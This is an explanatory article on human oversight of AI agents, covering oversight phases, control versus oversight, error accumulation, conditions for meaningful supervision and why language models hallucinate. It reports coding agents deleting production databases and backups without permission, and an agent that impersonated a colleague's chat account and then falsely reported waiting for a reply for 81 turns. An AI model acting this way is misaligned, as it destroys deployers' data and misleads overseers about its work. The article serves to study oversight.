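# Human oversight of AI agents and its limits

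## What is human oversight of AI, and what changes when the AI can act?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the supervision of an AI system by at least one person who can influence the system's actions or their effects. This closely follows the definition in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). Such influence includes stopping a running system, reversing a faulty decision, and adjusting settings to improve later results. Someone who can only watch does not reduce risk, but the power to intervene is only one of several things a supervisor needs.

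Lawmakers and companies rely heavily on human oversight. The European Union's AI Act makes it a main safeguard for high-risk systems. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that chatbot providers pass much of this job to users by telling them to check important answers. Researchers disagree about how well people do it. Sterz and colleagues report that operators caught automated systems' errors in some studies, but accepted wrong results or overrode correct ones in others.

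### An agent that pays refunds

A retailer that receives several hundred complaints a day might use an AI model to help answer them. In the simplest arrangement, the model reads each complaint and drafts a reply with a recommended refund. The draft is an output, something the system produces for a person to read or use. An employee reads it, corrects or discards it if necessary, and pays any refund herself. Until she pays, the only harm from a wrong recommendation is the time she spends on it.

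Now the retailer connects the model to its order records, email account and payment system, and tells it to settle the complaints. The model has become part of an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools. For one complaint, the agent may look up the order, compare the delivery date with the promised one, work out compensation, pay it and email the customer. Paying and emailing are actions because they change something outside the agent, but looking up an order is not an action.

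An agent issues a permission prompt when it stops before an action, such as an 84-dollar refund, and asks an employee to approve it. In plan approval, the agent lays out all its work in advance, and a manager accepts or rejects the plan before the first payment. The plan might be to refund the shipping fee on every parcel more than five days late, offer a voucher for the rest, and pass anything above 200 dollars to a manager. Each permission prompt shows a real payment to a real customer, but there may be hundreds of prompts. The manager can read a plan in a minute, but can't see from it that the agent will later misread a delivery date, because none of the payments exists yet.

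The employee and the manager are both supervisors here. The company that develops the agent is its provider, and the retailer that uses it is its deployer.

### Before, during and after

A person can supervise the refund agent before, during and after a run. Before it starts, a manager can cap the refunds, decide which cases need a person, and read the plan. While it runs, an employee can answer permission prompts, or watch a live list of payments and press stop. Afterwards, someone can read the log, try to recover money that went to the wrong people, and tighten the limits for the next run. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) call these phases specification, action and inspection. They match the phases to five tasks from Sheridan's older theory of how people supervise automated machinery: planning and teaching before the run, monitoring and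 intervening during it, and learning after it.

Limits set before an AI agent acts depend on people foreseeing what could go wrong. Live supervision depends on a person keeping up with the agent. Review afterwards helps the affected customer only if somebody can still repair the damage.

The phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe where a person stands relative to a system's cycle of observing, deciding and acting. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defines the phrases for weapons. With a human in the loop, a weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects and fires by itself, but an operator can override it. With humans out of the loop, it does both without human input. The US Defense Department calls the second kind a "human-supervised autonomous weapon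 system", according to Human Rights Watch (2013). Applied to refunds, the phrases describe an agent that waits for approval, an agent that pays while an employee watches and can stop it, and an agent that pays overnight with nobody there.

A person described as "on the loop" may have little control. Human Rights Watch treats a weapon as fully autonomous even with a person on the loop if the supervision is too limited to matter. It classes existing defence systems such as C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, as automatic rather than fully autonomous. Even with these systems, the operator's part can be small. Robotic warfare expert Peter W. Singer, whom the organisation quotes, put the time available for a veto at half a second.

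Phrases like "in the loop" also don't fit supervision in advance well. A manager who sets a refund cap on Monday and then goes on holiday is out of the loop in ordinary speech, but her cap still applies to every refund. Baum and colleagues call setting limits in advance "anticipatory oversight" and think agents need more of it.

Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea of a human in the loop to three lineages. In aviation, the person is an operator who must prevent unintended harm by an automated system. In the debate about autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, people label data or correct a model, and developers use their responses to train it further. An employee who clicks "approve" on a refund may now do all three at once, because she guards against a mistake, authorises a payment and may produce training data. These roles can conflict. If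 she approves the refund without checking it because she is tired, she has still authorised the payment. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers count approvals as success, training may favour confident summaries that people approve with little scrutiny.

### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) argues that writers on AI confuse two kinds of supervision, control and oversight. Control is operational, takes place before or during operation, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either consists of policy and governance or takes place after the event, and it mostly detects failures, remedies them, or gives people a reason to avoid future ones. In the paper's terms, all preventive oversight needs control to work. A refund cap in the payment software is control, and so is an employee's refusal at a permission prompt. A monthly audit of refunds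 is oversight. The audit may find that the agent paid some customers twice, but it prevents the next double payment only if somebody then changes the software or the limits.

The line between oversight and control is not always sharp. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory where an inspector rejects faulty pieces made by machines. The inspector oversees the machines after they have done their work if the two are regarded as separate systems, but is a human in the loop who controls what leaves the factory if they are regarded as one. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to management, and ask it to state which method of supervision it uses and how the method achieves its purpose. They also describe "active oversight", in which a person watches a running system and steps in. This doesn't fit neatly with their own definitions, so they treat the watching as oversight that triggers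 an act of control.

The term "oversight" is commonly used more broadly to include intervention during operation, as it is by Sterz and colleagues and in the AI Act. The narrower distinction is still useful because a company that promises "human oversight" may mean that someone can stop a payment or that someone will read about it a month later.

### What changes when the system acts

In late 2026 the strongest agents, working alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR (2026), a research organisation that rates AI models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human, found that this task length kept growing exponentially through 2025.

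An AI's output has no effect until someone uses it, but an agent's actions take effect at once unless somebody has built in a pause. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, along with its backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the organisation's register of AI incidents, reports that a 30-hour outage followed. The founder, Jeremy Crane, gave his own account of the incident, and according to Information Age he said the agent had no permission to delete the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* also covers his account, in which a single command was enough because the cloud provider's system let it wipe the backups too. A person watching the agent's log would have seen the deletion too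 late to prevent it. Only a limit or a prompt placed before the command could have helped. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers a similar allegation by a developer, with a deletion rate of more than 460 files a second.

Some actions can't be undone. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an engineer can reset a test database but can't take back a sent message. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that reportedly wiped a finished season from a production server.

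Retrying a request can make things worse by duplicating its effect. If the payment service pays a refund but its confirmation gets lost, an agent that assumes the refund failed and tries again will pay the customer twice. Wang and colleagues cite two benchmark tests from 2026 that measure this kind of mistake. In UndoBench, retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. In LIMBO, leading models duplicated a request that was still in progress, or that had reached them a second time, in 56 to 74% of episodes. Giving every request a unique label, so that the receiving system can recognise repeats, cut LIMBO's duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The label is control in Manheim and Homewood's sense, and it works without anyone watching.

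An agent can also take too many actions for a person to review each one. Baum and colleagues imagine a secretary agent that sorts the mail of a research group's leader, drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approves every item, the agent saves her little work. If she looks only at overall patterns, she may miss a reply that tells a journalist about unpublished work. Baum and colleagues conclude that, before the agent starts, she should set down rules, values and conditions for referring cases back to her, and then revise them after each round. Their argument works best where single items matter little. Where one action can destroy a database, a person can approve that action in a few seconds and keep almost all the benefit of delegation.

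A supervisor also has to read more than the agent's actions. Mitchell and colleagues list its written reasoning, its choice of tools, the details it passes to them, its changing plans and its exchanges with other software, all of which arrive faster than a person can review them. Many companies seem to avoid the problem by keeping runs short. Pan and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, studied 86 deployed systems and found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened.

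The person who has to read all this is often also the customer. Mitchell and colleagues describe the user of an agent as pursuing her own goal while also granting permissions, checking accuracy, judging whether each step is safe and trying to foresee its consequences. A shop owner who bought a refund agent to save time has an incentive to approve its requests, and people who face repeated prompts tend to stop reading them closely.

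### How errors add up

An agent is more likely to make a mistake in a longer run. Suppose the refund agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and a batch of complaints takes 50 steps. The chance of a faultless run is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the agent makes at least one mistake in almost two out of three runs.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives the general formula for the chance of a faultless run as *p*ᵗ, where *p* is the reliability of each step and *t* is the number of steps. The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, errors are independent, and the agent never corrects itself. Under this formula, small gains in reliability also allow much longer runs. The chance of a faultless run drops below one half at 35 steps when each step is 98% reliable, at 69 steps when it is 99% reliable, and at 693 steps when it is 99.9% reliable.

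Real agents depart from these assumptions in both directions. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, gave 19 models jobs to do on simulated online services, singly and in chains of up to 20. The models passed 93% of the single jobs. If failures were independent, they would have passed about 41% of the longest chains, but they passed 74%, or 61% if chains that no model ever passed are included. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checked only the last job and the earlier steps it depended on. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest to correlated competence, meaning that a model that handles the early jobs in one simulated world tends to handle the later ones too. For such agents, the 36% estimate would be too pessimistic.

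Other evidence suggests that one mistake makes later ones more likely. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sinha and colleagues planted wrong results in the record of a model's earlier work, and the model's later accuracy fell. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), agents seldom recover from a first mistake and rarely detect it. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The typical error occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it cannot show how often agents correct their own mistakes.

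Wang and colleagues also cite a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply, so a supervisor who read only those reports would have seen nothing wrong.

A small probability model by Wang and colleagues illustrates how much detecting errors can help. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If errors are never corrected, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a run with an error has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. The numbers are illustrative, and the agent makes new errors at the same rate in both cases. In this model, finding and correcting errors in time, whether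 by a person or software, prevents more than half of the failures.

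## What makes supervision by a person meaningful?

A person can be present and still fail to find an agent's errors in time. Laws and guidelines call for "meaningful" or "effective" human oversight, often without defining either word. Sterz and colleagues reason that organisations set up oversight mainly to reduce risk, so a supervisor needs whatever it takes to do that. They list four requirements: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

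### The four conditions

Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects enough to affect the risk. How much is needed depends on the job. Someone who oversees a factory robot may need a stop button, but someone who oversees an AI tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its output and report any problems to the provider.

Suppose the employee watching the refund agent sees 8,400 dollars about to go to the wrong account. She understands the problem, is wide awake and wants to prevent the loss. She presses stop, but the button only closes her own window and the agent carries on. She lacks only causal power. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a "pseudo-option", a choice that seems to give influence but makes no relevant difference. A button that works too late is no better, as in the PocketOS case, where the deletion took nine seconds.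 An unattractive option still gives causal power if it works, as when someone can halt a whole production line but doing so is expensive.

Pseudo-options can arise even when the hardware works. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes several cases in which the organisation itself took away people's power to intervene. In one, Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort jobseekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers had the formal authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In another, the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was applied.

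Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and know how to reduce it. Suppose a permission prompt shows a shop manager a line of database code. She can refuse, she is attentive, and she cares about the shop's data, but she can't tell whether the command lists last year's orders or deletes them, so her answer is a guess. She could refuse every command she doesn't understand, but then the agent would get little done. The EDPS reports a similar problem in the Basque Country, where judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner.

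Self-control means that a supervisor can decide on any course of action open to her and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep, drugs or a seizure can take it away. Boredom can too, if watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person can't keep her mind from wandering. This condition is hard to separate from the others, because a bored supervisor who misses a warning also doesn't know about the danger. Sterz and colleagues accept that self-control often comes first and the other abilities depend on it. The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy, because putting more information on the screen won't help a supervisor who has stopped looking at it.

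A lack of self-control can also be hard to distinguish from bad intentions. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the EDPS, investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. If an ordinary person could not have stayed attentive through hours of uneventful driving, she lacked self-control in this sense, but if she could have watched the road and chose not to, her intentions were at fault. The investigators also criticised Uber because its system did too little to detect or prevent such distraction.

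A supervisor has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce risks while giving proper weight to other interests, such as those of the system's users. The clearest failure is malice, as when a racist who oversees university admissions deliberately overrides high rankings for applicants of colour. Ordinary incentives can also undermine these intentions. For example, an employer might pay a reviewer for each refund she approves. She is alert, understands the records and can refuse any refund, but she loses money each time she does. The pay scheme will probably lead her to stop looking for reasons to refuse, although a conscientious reviewer might accept the loss.

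Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, used automated data matching to claim money back from welfare recipients. Employees were supposed to review the debt notices, but their performance targets rewarded them for issuing more. The EDPS considers that the staff had the power and understanding to override the system, at least in theory, but lacked the necessary intentions. Efforts to make reviewers more careful can also backfire. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who has to file a report after every override may let a bad output stand because she has no good explanation ready.

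All four conditions come in degrees. Sterz and colleagues count a supervisor as effective if she meets them well enough for her context, and they deliberately leave open how much is enough.

### Is an effective supervisor a responsible one with good intentions?

Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility in almost the same terms as effective supervision. A person is morally responsible for something if and only if she has causal power over it, knows enough about her situation, and can decide what to do and follow through. An effective supervisor is therefore a morally responsible person with fitting intentions.

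Under the formula, an employee whose stop button does nothing is neither effective nor responsible, so her employer can't present her as a safeguard before an accident or blame her after it. The reviewer paid per approval is ineffective but still responsible. She could have refused the bad refund, so it is fair to ask why she didn't.

The formula follows directly from the two definitions, so its correctness depends on whether the definition of responsibility is right. A standard example in philosophy suggests that this definition needs a qualification about time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, discuss a drunk driver who causes a serious accident. She is unfit to control the car at the moment of the crash, but people hold her responsible because she chose to drink knowing she would drive. A supervisor who arrives drunk for a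 night shift is in the same position.

The formula works only if "responsible" means responsible through what the supervisor can know and do during the shift. One could defend the definition by saying that she met its conditions earlier, when she decided to drink. But she would then be responsible for whatever she misses at two in the morning, and if she also sincerely wanted to prevent harm, the formula would wrongly count her as an effective supervisor.

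Power, knowledge and self-control may not always be sufficient for responsibility, either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recall a well-known thought experiment in which a captain tells a man named Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, or else all of them will be. Jim knows the facts and his choice makes a difference, but the philosopher Frances Kamm traces the responsibility to the captain, who created the choice. Managers who tell a reviewer to clear 400 cases a day or lose her job do something similar on a smaller scale. Sterz and colleagues partly account for this by allowing several people to share responsibility, but they don't explain how to divide it, which is usually what people in a workplace argue about.

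### Ability or results

Sterz and colleagues use "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms, but the EDPS defines them separately. It calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions and is more than a formality or symbolic gesture. It calls oversight effective if it has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes", above all by preventing or reducing harm and promoting fairness. Both definitions depend on results, whereas Sterz and colleagues focus on what the supervisor is able and willing to do. The EDPS doesn't treat this as a conflict and adopts their four conditions as necessary for effective oversight, but the two approaches sometimes lead to different conclusions about the same case.

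Suppose the refund agent settles 300 complaints in one day without a mistake, while an employee who meets all four conditions watches every payment. She is effective by the standard of ability, but she has no impact on that day's results because there is nothing to correct.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call a person in the loop a "gate" and a person on the loop a "switch". An employee who answers an AI agent's permission prompts is a gate. One who watches the agent make payments and can step in is a switch. As long as she doesn't step in, she makes no causal difference to any payment, but in Baum and Laux's view she still contributes, because she would have stopped a faulty one. They count this kind of watching as a large part of effective oversight.

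When a system makes no mistakes, a person who checks its recommendations and one who approves them without looking leave the same record. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. It is impossible to tell from that figure alone whether the officers checked every case or none.

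The approaches also differ on lucky outcomes. A half-asleep reviewer who clicks "refuse" by mistake may block a fraudulent payment. The result is good, but a sensible employer would not rely on her again.

The hardest case is a careful supervisor who makes matters worse by overruling correct refunds. By the EDPS's definition, her oversight is ineffective. Sterz and colleagues could reply that she lacked epistemic access, since they count knowledge as sufficient when it is enough for her to achieve her objectives. This would preserve their definition, but if every failure proves that some condition was not sufficiently met, an employer can't be sure beforehand that a supervisor meets the conditions.

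In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) take a position between the two, assessing oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Two of them, Markus Langer and Kevin Baum, also co-wrote the paper that set out the four conditions. Considering the likelihood of harm accounts for all these cases. The attentive employee lowers it even on a day when nothing goes wrong, the sleepy reviewer doesn't lower it by being lucky once, and the supervisor who keeps overruling correct refunds raises it.

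Measuring a likelihood takes time, however. If one payment in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a retailer that makes 300 payments a day will see a bad one about once a month on average, and will need much longer to tell whether supervision helps. But it can check on the first day whether the stop button works and whether the reviewer understands the prompts. It therefore makes sense to call oversight "effective" only if it actually prevents or reduces harm, and to treat the four conditions as giving a supervisor a fair chance of achieving that.

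### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider the whole arrangement of machines, designers, managers and users, not just the individual supervisor. They ask when it is under "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. They argue that having a person in the loop isn't enough, because that person may lack the information to judge what the machine is doing, or may influence only the less important parts of the process.

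The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is truly her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this process to include machines through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in its environment. Good results don't prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies, apparently without error. Most of the wolf photographs in its training data showed snow, and the classifier relied on the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Tracking therefore depends on what the system would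 do if the facts were different, an idea they take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge.

A refund agent could fail in the same way. Perhaps all of January's late parcels came from one courier, and the agent has learned to give a refund whenever it sees that courier's name. Its January refunds are all correct, so an employee who compared them with the complaints would find no fault. But when another courier runs late in February, the agent gives the affected customers no refunds. To find the problem beforehand, the employee would have had to test the agent on a late parcel from a different courier.

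The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show how a weapon can fail this condition without anyone intending harm. The programmers know its limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training or experience with it, so nobody meets both requirements. The same problem can arise between a provider and a deployer if the provider's engineers know that a refund agent misreads some delivery dates but the retailer's manager, who answers to the customers, does not.

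This account accepts different cases from the four conditions. It doesn't require anyone to be watching at the time, so the manager who sets a refund cap on Monday and goes on holiday may still have meaningful control. People can also gain control by changing the surroundings, for instance by giving automated vehicles that can't deal safely with cyclists their own lane. On this account, even someone with bad aims can have meaningful control, such as a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack and gets the result she wanted. Sterz and colleagues would call her oversight ineffective because her intentions don't fit the role.

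The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. The retailer wants to pay as little as it can, and the customer wants what she is owed. An agent that faithfully follows the retailer's wishes satisfies the condition only if the retailer's reasons are the ones that count. People can disagree about that even when they agree on every technical fact.

### Green's objection

Sterz and colleagues set out what a supervisor needs, but Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, doubts that supervisors can usually have it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveys 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials remain free to depart from the machine's output, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. He finds two flaws in these policies.

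The evidence suggests that people are unable to do what oversight policies ask of them. Psychologists have documented how people come to rely on automated advice, but the task itself is also difficult. Lisanne Bainbridge, whose 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* the European Data Protection Supervisor quotes, pointed out that organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. She called this "an impossible task". If she is right, training and better screens may never enable some supervisors to understand enough of what the system is doing to oversee it.

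The second flaw follows from the first. If people can't catch a system's errors, requiring them to try makes the system look acceptable without fixing it. Green argues that such rules give agencies a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability. One of his examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016 allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, relying on their freedom to depart from it. Green argues that this freedom protects a defendant only if judges can tell when the score is wrong.

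Green would shift the main burden from the individual to the institution, in two stages. A government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show empirical evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. Green does not want to abolish human oversight, but in 2025 he still held that it does not always work. He told the *Financial Times* that overseers "are on a tight schedule" with many cases, as quoted by the Ford School (2025), where he teaches.

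Green wrote about governments, and his remedy fits them best. A retailer that buys a refund agent has no public to vote on the purchase, but before relying on its reviewers, it could still demand evidence that they catch bad payments. Institutional review also happens mostly before an agent is used, when nobody has seen the specific mistakes it will make late in a long task.

### Replies to Green

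Defenders of individual oversight accept much of this. Sterz and colleagues warn against both dismissing oversight and writing it into law without a clear idea of what makes it work. They point to designs that give people a task they can do. In one, the system produces a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, the system uses that answer; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, decisions were more accurate when people chose from such a set. This design answers Green when a task has a correct answer and the system's uncertainty is a good guide to its mistakes. It helps less when an agent is confidently wrong.

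Gaube and colleagues reply that no single person should have to catch everything. They propose at least three layers of oversight. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-written report, a system designer follows performance over many patients and retrains the system if it gets worse, and a compliance officer uses patient reports to demand retraining. Two of these layers deal with the system rather than single decisions, which brings the proposal close to Green's position. They also concede, citing him, that oversight may sometimes not be humanly possible.

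A more practical reply is that many supervisors fail because their jobs are badly designed. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with four groups of three people with a background in psychology or computer science. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test anyway and found it ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as learning where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline cases. Faas and colleagues conclude that supervisors need a clear role, insight into how the AI reaches its decisions, a real contribution to make, and contact with colleagues. The workshops show how a dozen people experienced the work, but not whether a better design would have led them to catch more wrong marks,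 which is the evidence Green asks for.

The EDPS recommends training, sufficient time for review and interfaces that encourage critical thinking, but it also wants institutional review alongside human oversight, such as public evaluation and approval before deployment. It draws on the legal scholar Johann Laux, who assumes that supervisors may be mistaken or biased and proposes "institutionalised distrust" in response. He would rotate people through supervisory roles, have several people decide together, publish the results of their performance tests, and let those affected go to court.

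Institutions also have weaknesses. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system, either a version designed to reduce bias or one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The EDPS infers that institutionalised distrust may fail where an organisation's own norms are biased. It would not entrust some systems to any supervisor. For example, it wants organisations to reject emotion recognition in recruitment, however carefully someone reviews the results.

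## Why do AI systems give wrong answers that users miss?

Even an alert supervisor with the power to intervene will approve a wrong answer if nothing about it looks wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports what three chatbots answered when asked what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and no chatbot said it didn't know.

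Researchers use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood that a language model states with confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the first stage of training makes such errors likely even if the training text contains no falsehoods, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward models for guessing. Most of the team have worked at OpenAI.

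### Telling true from false

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and so learns which statements are probable. Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with judging whether a given statement is true. A model that can do the first can also be used for the second, by accepting any statement to which it gives a high enough probability. If this method often fails to separate true statements from false ones, the model will also produce falsehoods.

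To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the items are true statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half are plausible false ones picked at random. The model "accepts" an item if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. They then prove that

err ≥ 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of falsehoods in what the model generates, errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of test items it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, compares the total probability of accepted statements under the model with their total probability in the training text. So the rate at which a model generates falsehoods is at least twice the rate at which it misjudges statements, minus two corrections that are often small.

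The factor of two comes from the way the test is built. Each false statement that the model wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice as much. True statements that the model wrongly rejects lead to errors less directly. If δ is small, the model gives rejected statements about as much total probability as the training text does. The true ones can account for only a little of that total, because they are few and each has a low probability, so the rest falls on false statements.

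Suppose a model has learned nothing about a person's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. Each date's probability is 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364 set by the 364 false dates, so the model rejects every date. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so the model misjudges half the test. Because it accepts nothing, δ is zero and the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

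A model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood. Its probabilities no longer match the training text, so δ is large and the bound allows an error rate of zero. Hallucinations are therefore not inevitable, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also points out. But some questions will always be unanswerable, so a model that never errs must sometimes decline to answer.

### Facts that appear once

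Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so models learn them well. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how often a model will meet unseen facts like these. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them are the only ones of their species on her list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

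The rule implies that a freshly pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts δ and some corrections, which come to about one percentage point for birthdays with a billion training examples. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because they appear many times in the text.

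The rule gives a minimum, and other causes can push the error rate above it. Invented references are a prominent kind of hallucination, even though books and articles are usually mentioned many times in training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. They also report that in ten trials, the model DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Counting letters is hard for models because they process text in chunks that are often longer than a letter. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

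A model can also give a wrong answer when it has learned the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. The researchers think that the common link between short distances and walking influences the answer more than the purpose of the trip does.

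In one study, models answered 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists until a final fact ruled one out. Between 2.5% and 37.2% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model and its settings. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. A user who tests a model with simple factual questions may therefore trust it too much on a question that combines those facts.

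### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce falsehoods, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed use this kind of scoring. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for a fair answer with factual errors.

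On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The company's later GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer most questions. A ranking based only on accuracy would still put o4-mini ahead, even though it gave far more wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues would tell the model in each question how much a mistake costs. For a confidence threshold *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives it as 2, which is a misprint.)

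Under ordinary grading, a model that guesses with 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 points. If wrong answers lose 3 points, its expected score is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3, or minus 0.6 points, so it does better to say it doesn't know. The expected score from answering is zero at 75% confidence and 0.2 points at 80%. With the same penalty applied to the SimpleQA results, GPT-5-mini loses about 46 points per 100 questions and o4-mini about 210, which reverses their order.

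The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce errors in four leading models. Each model answered a question twice and withheld its answers if they disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%, but correct ones also fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cares only about accuracy would reject the method. However, when the questions included the scoring rule, the method raised every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers that the researchers tried.

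This experiment shows that a more careful system would rank higher under different grading. It doesn't show that grading causes hallucinations, because nobody trained a model under the new rule, so that claim rests on a plausible argument about incentives. Stating the penalty also wasn't enough to make the models cautious. Without the double-checking, all four scored below zero when each mistake lost them 3 points, so they would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people seldom tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers.

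### How sure a wrong answer sounds

Wrong answers would do less harm if models gave a confidence level with each answer. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. With a well-calibrated model, a supervisor could concentrate on the low-confidence answers.

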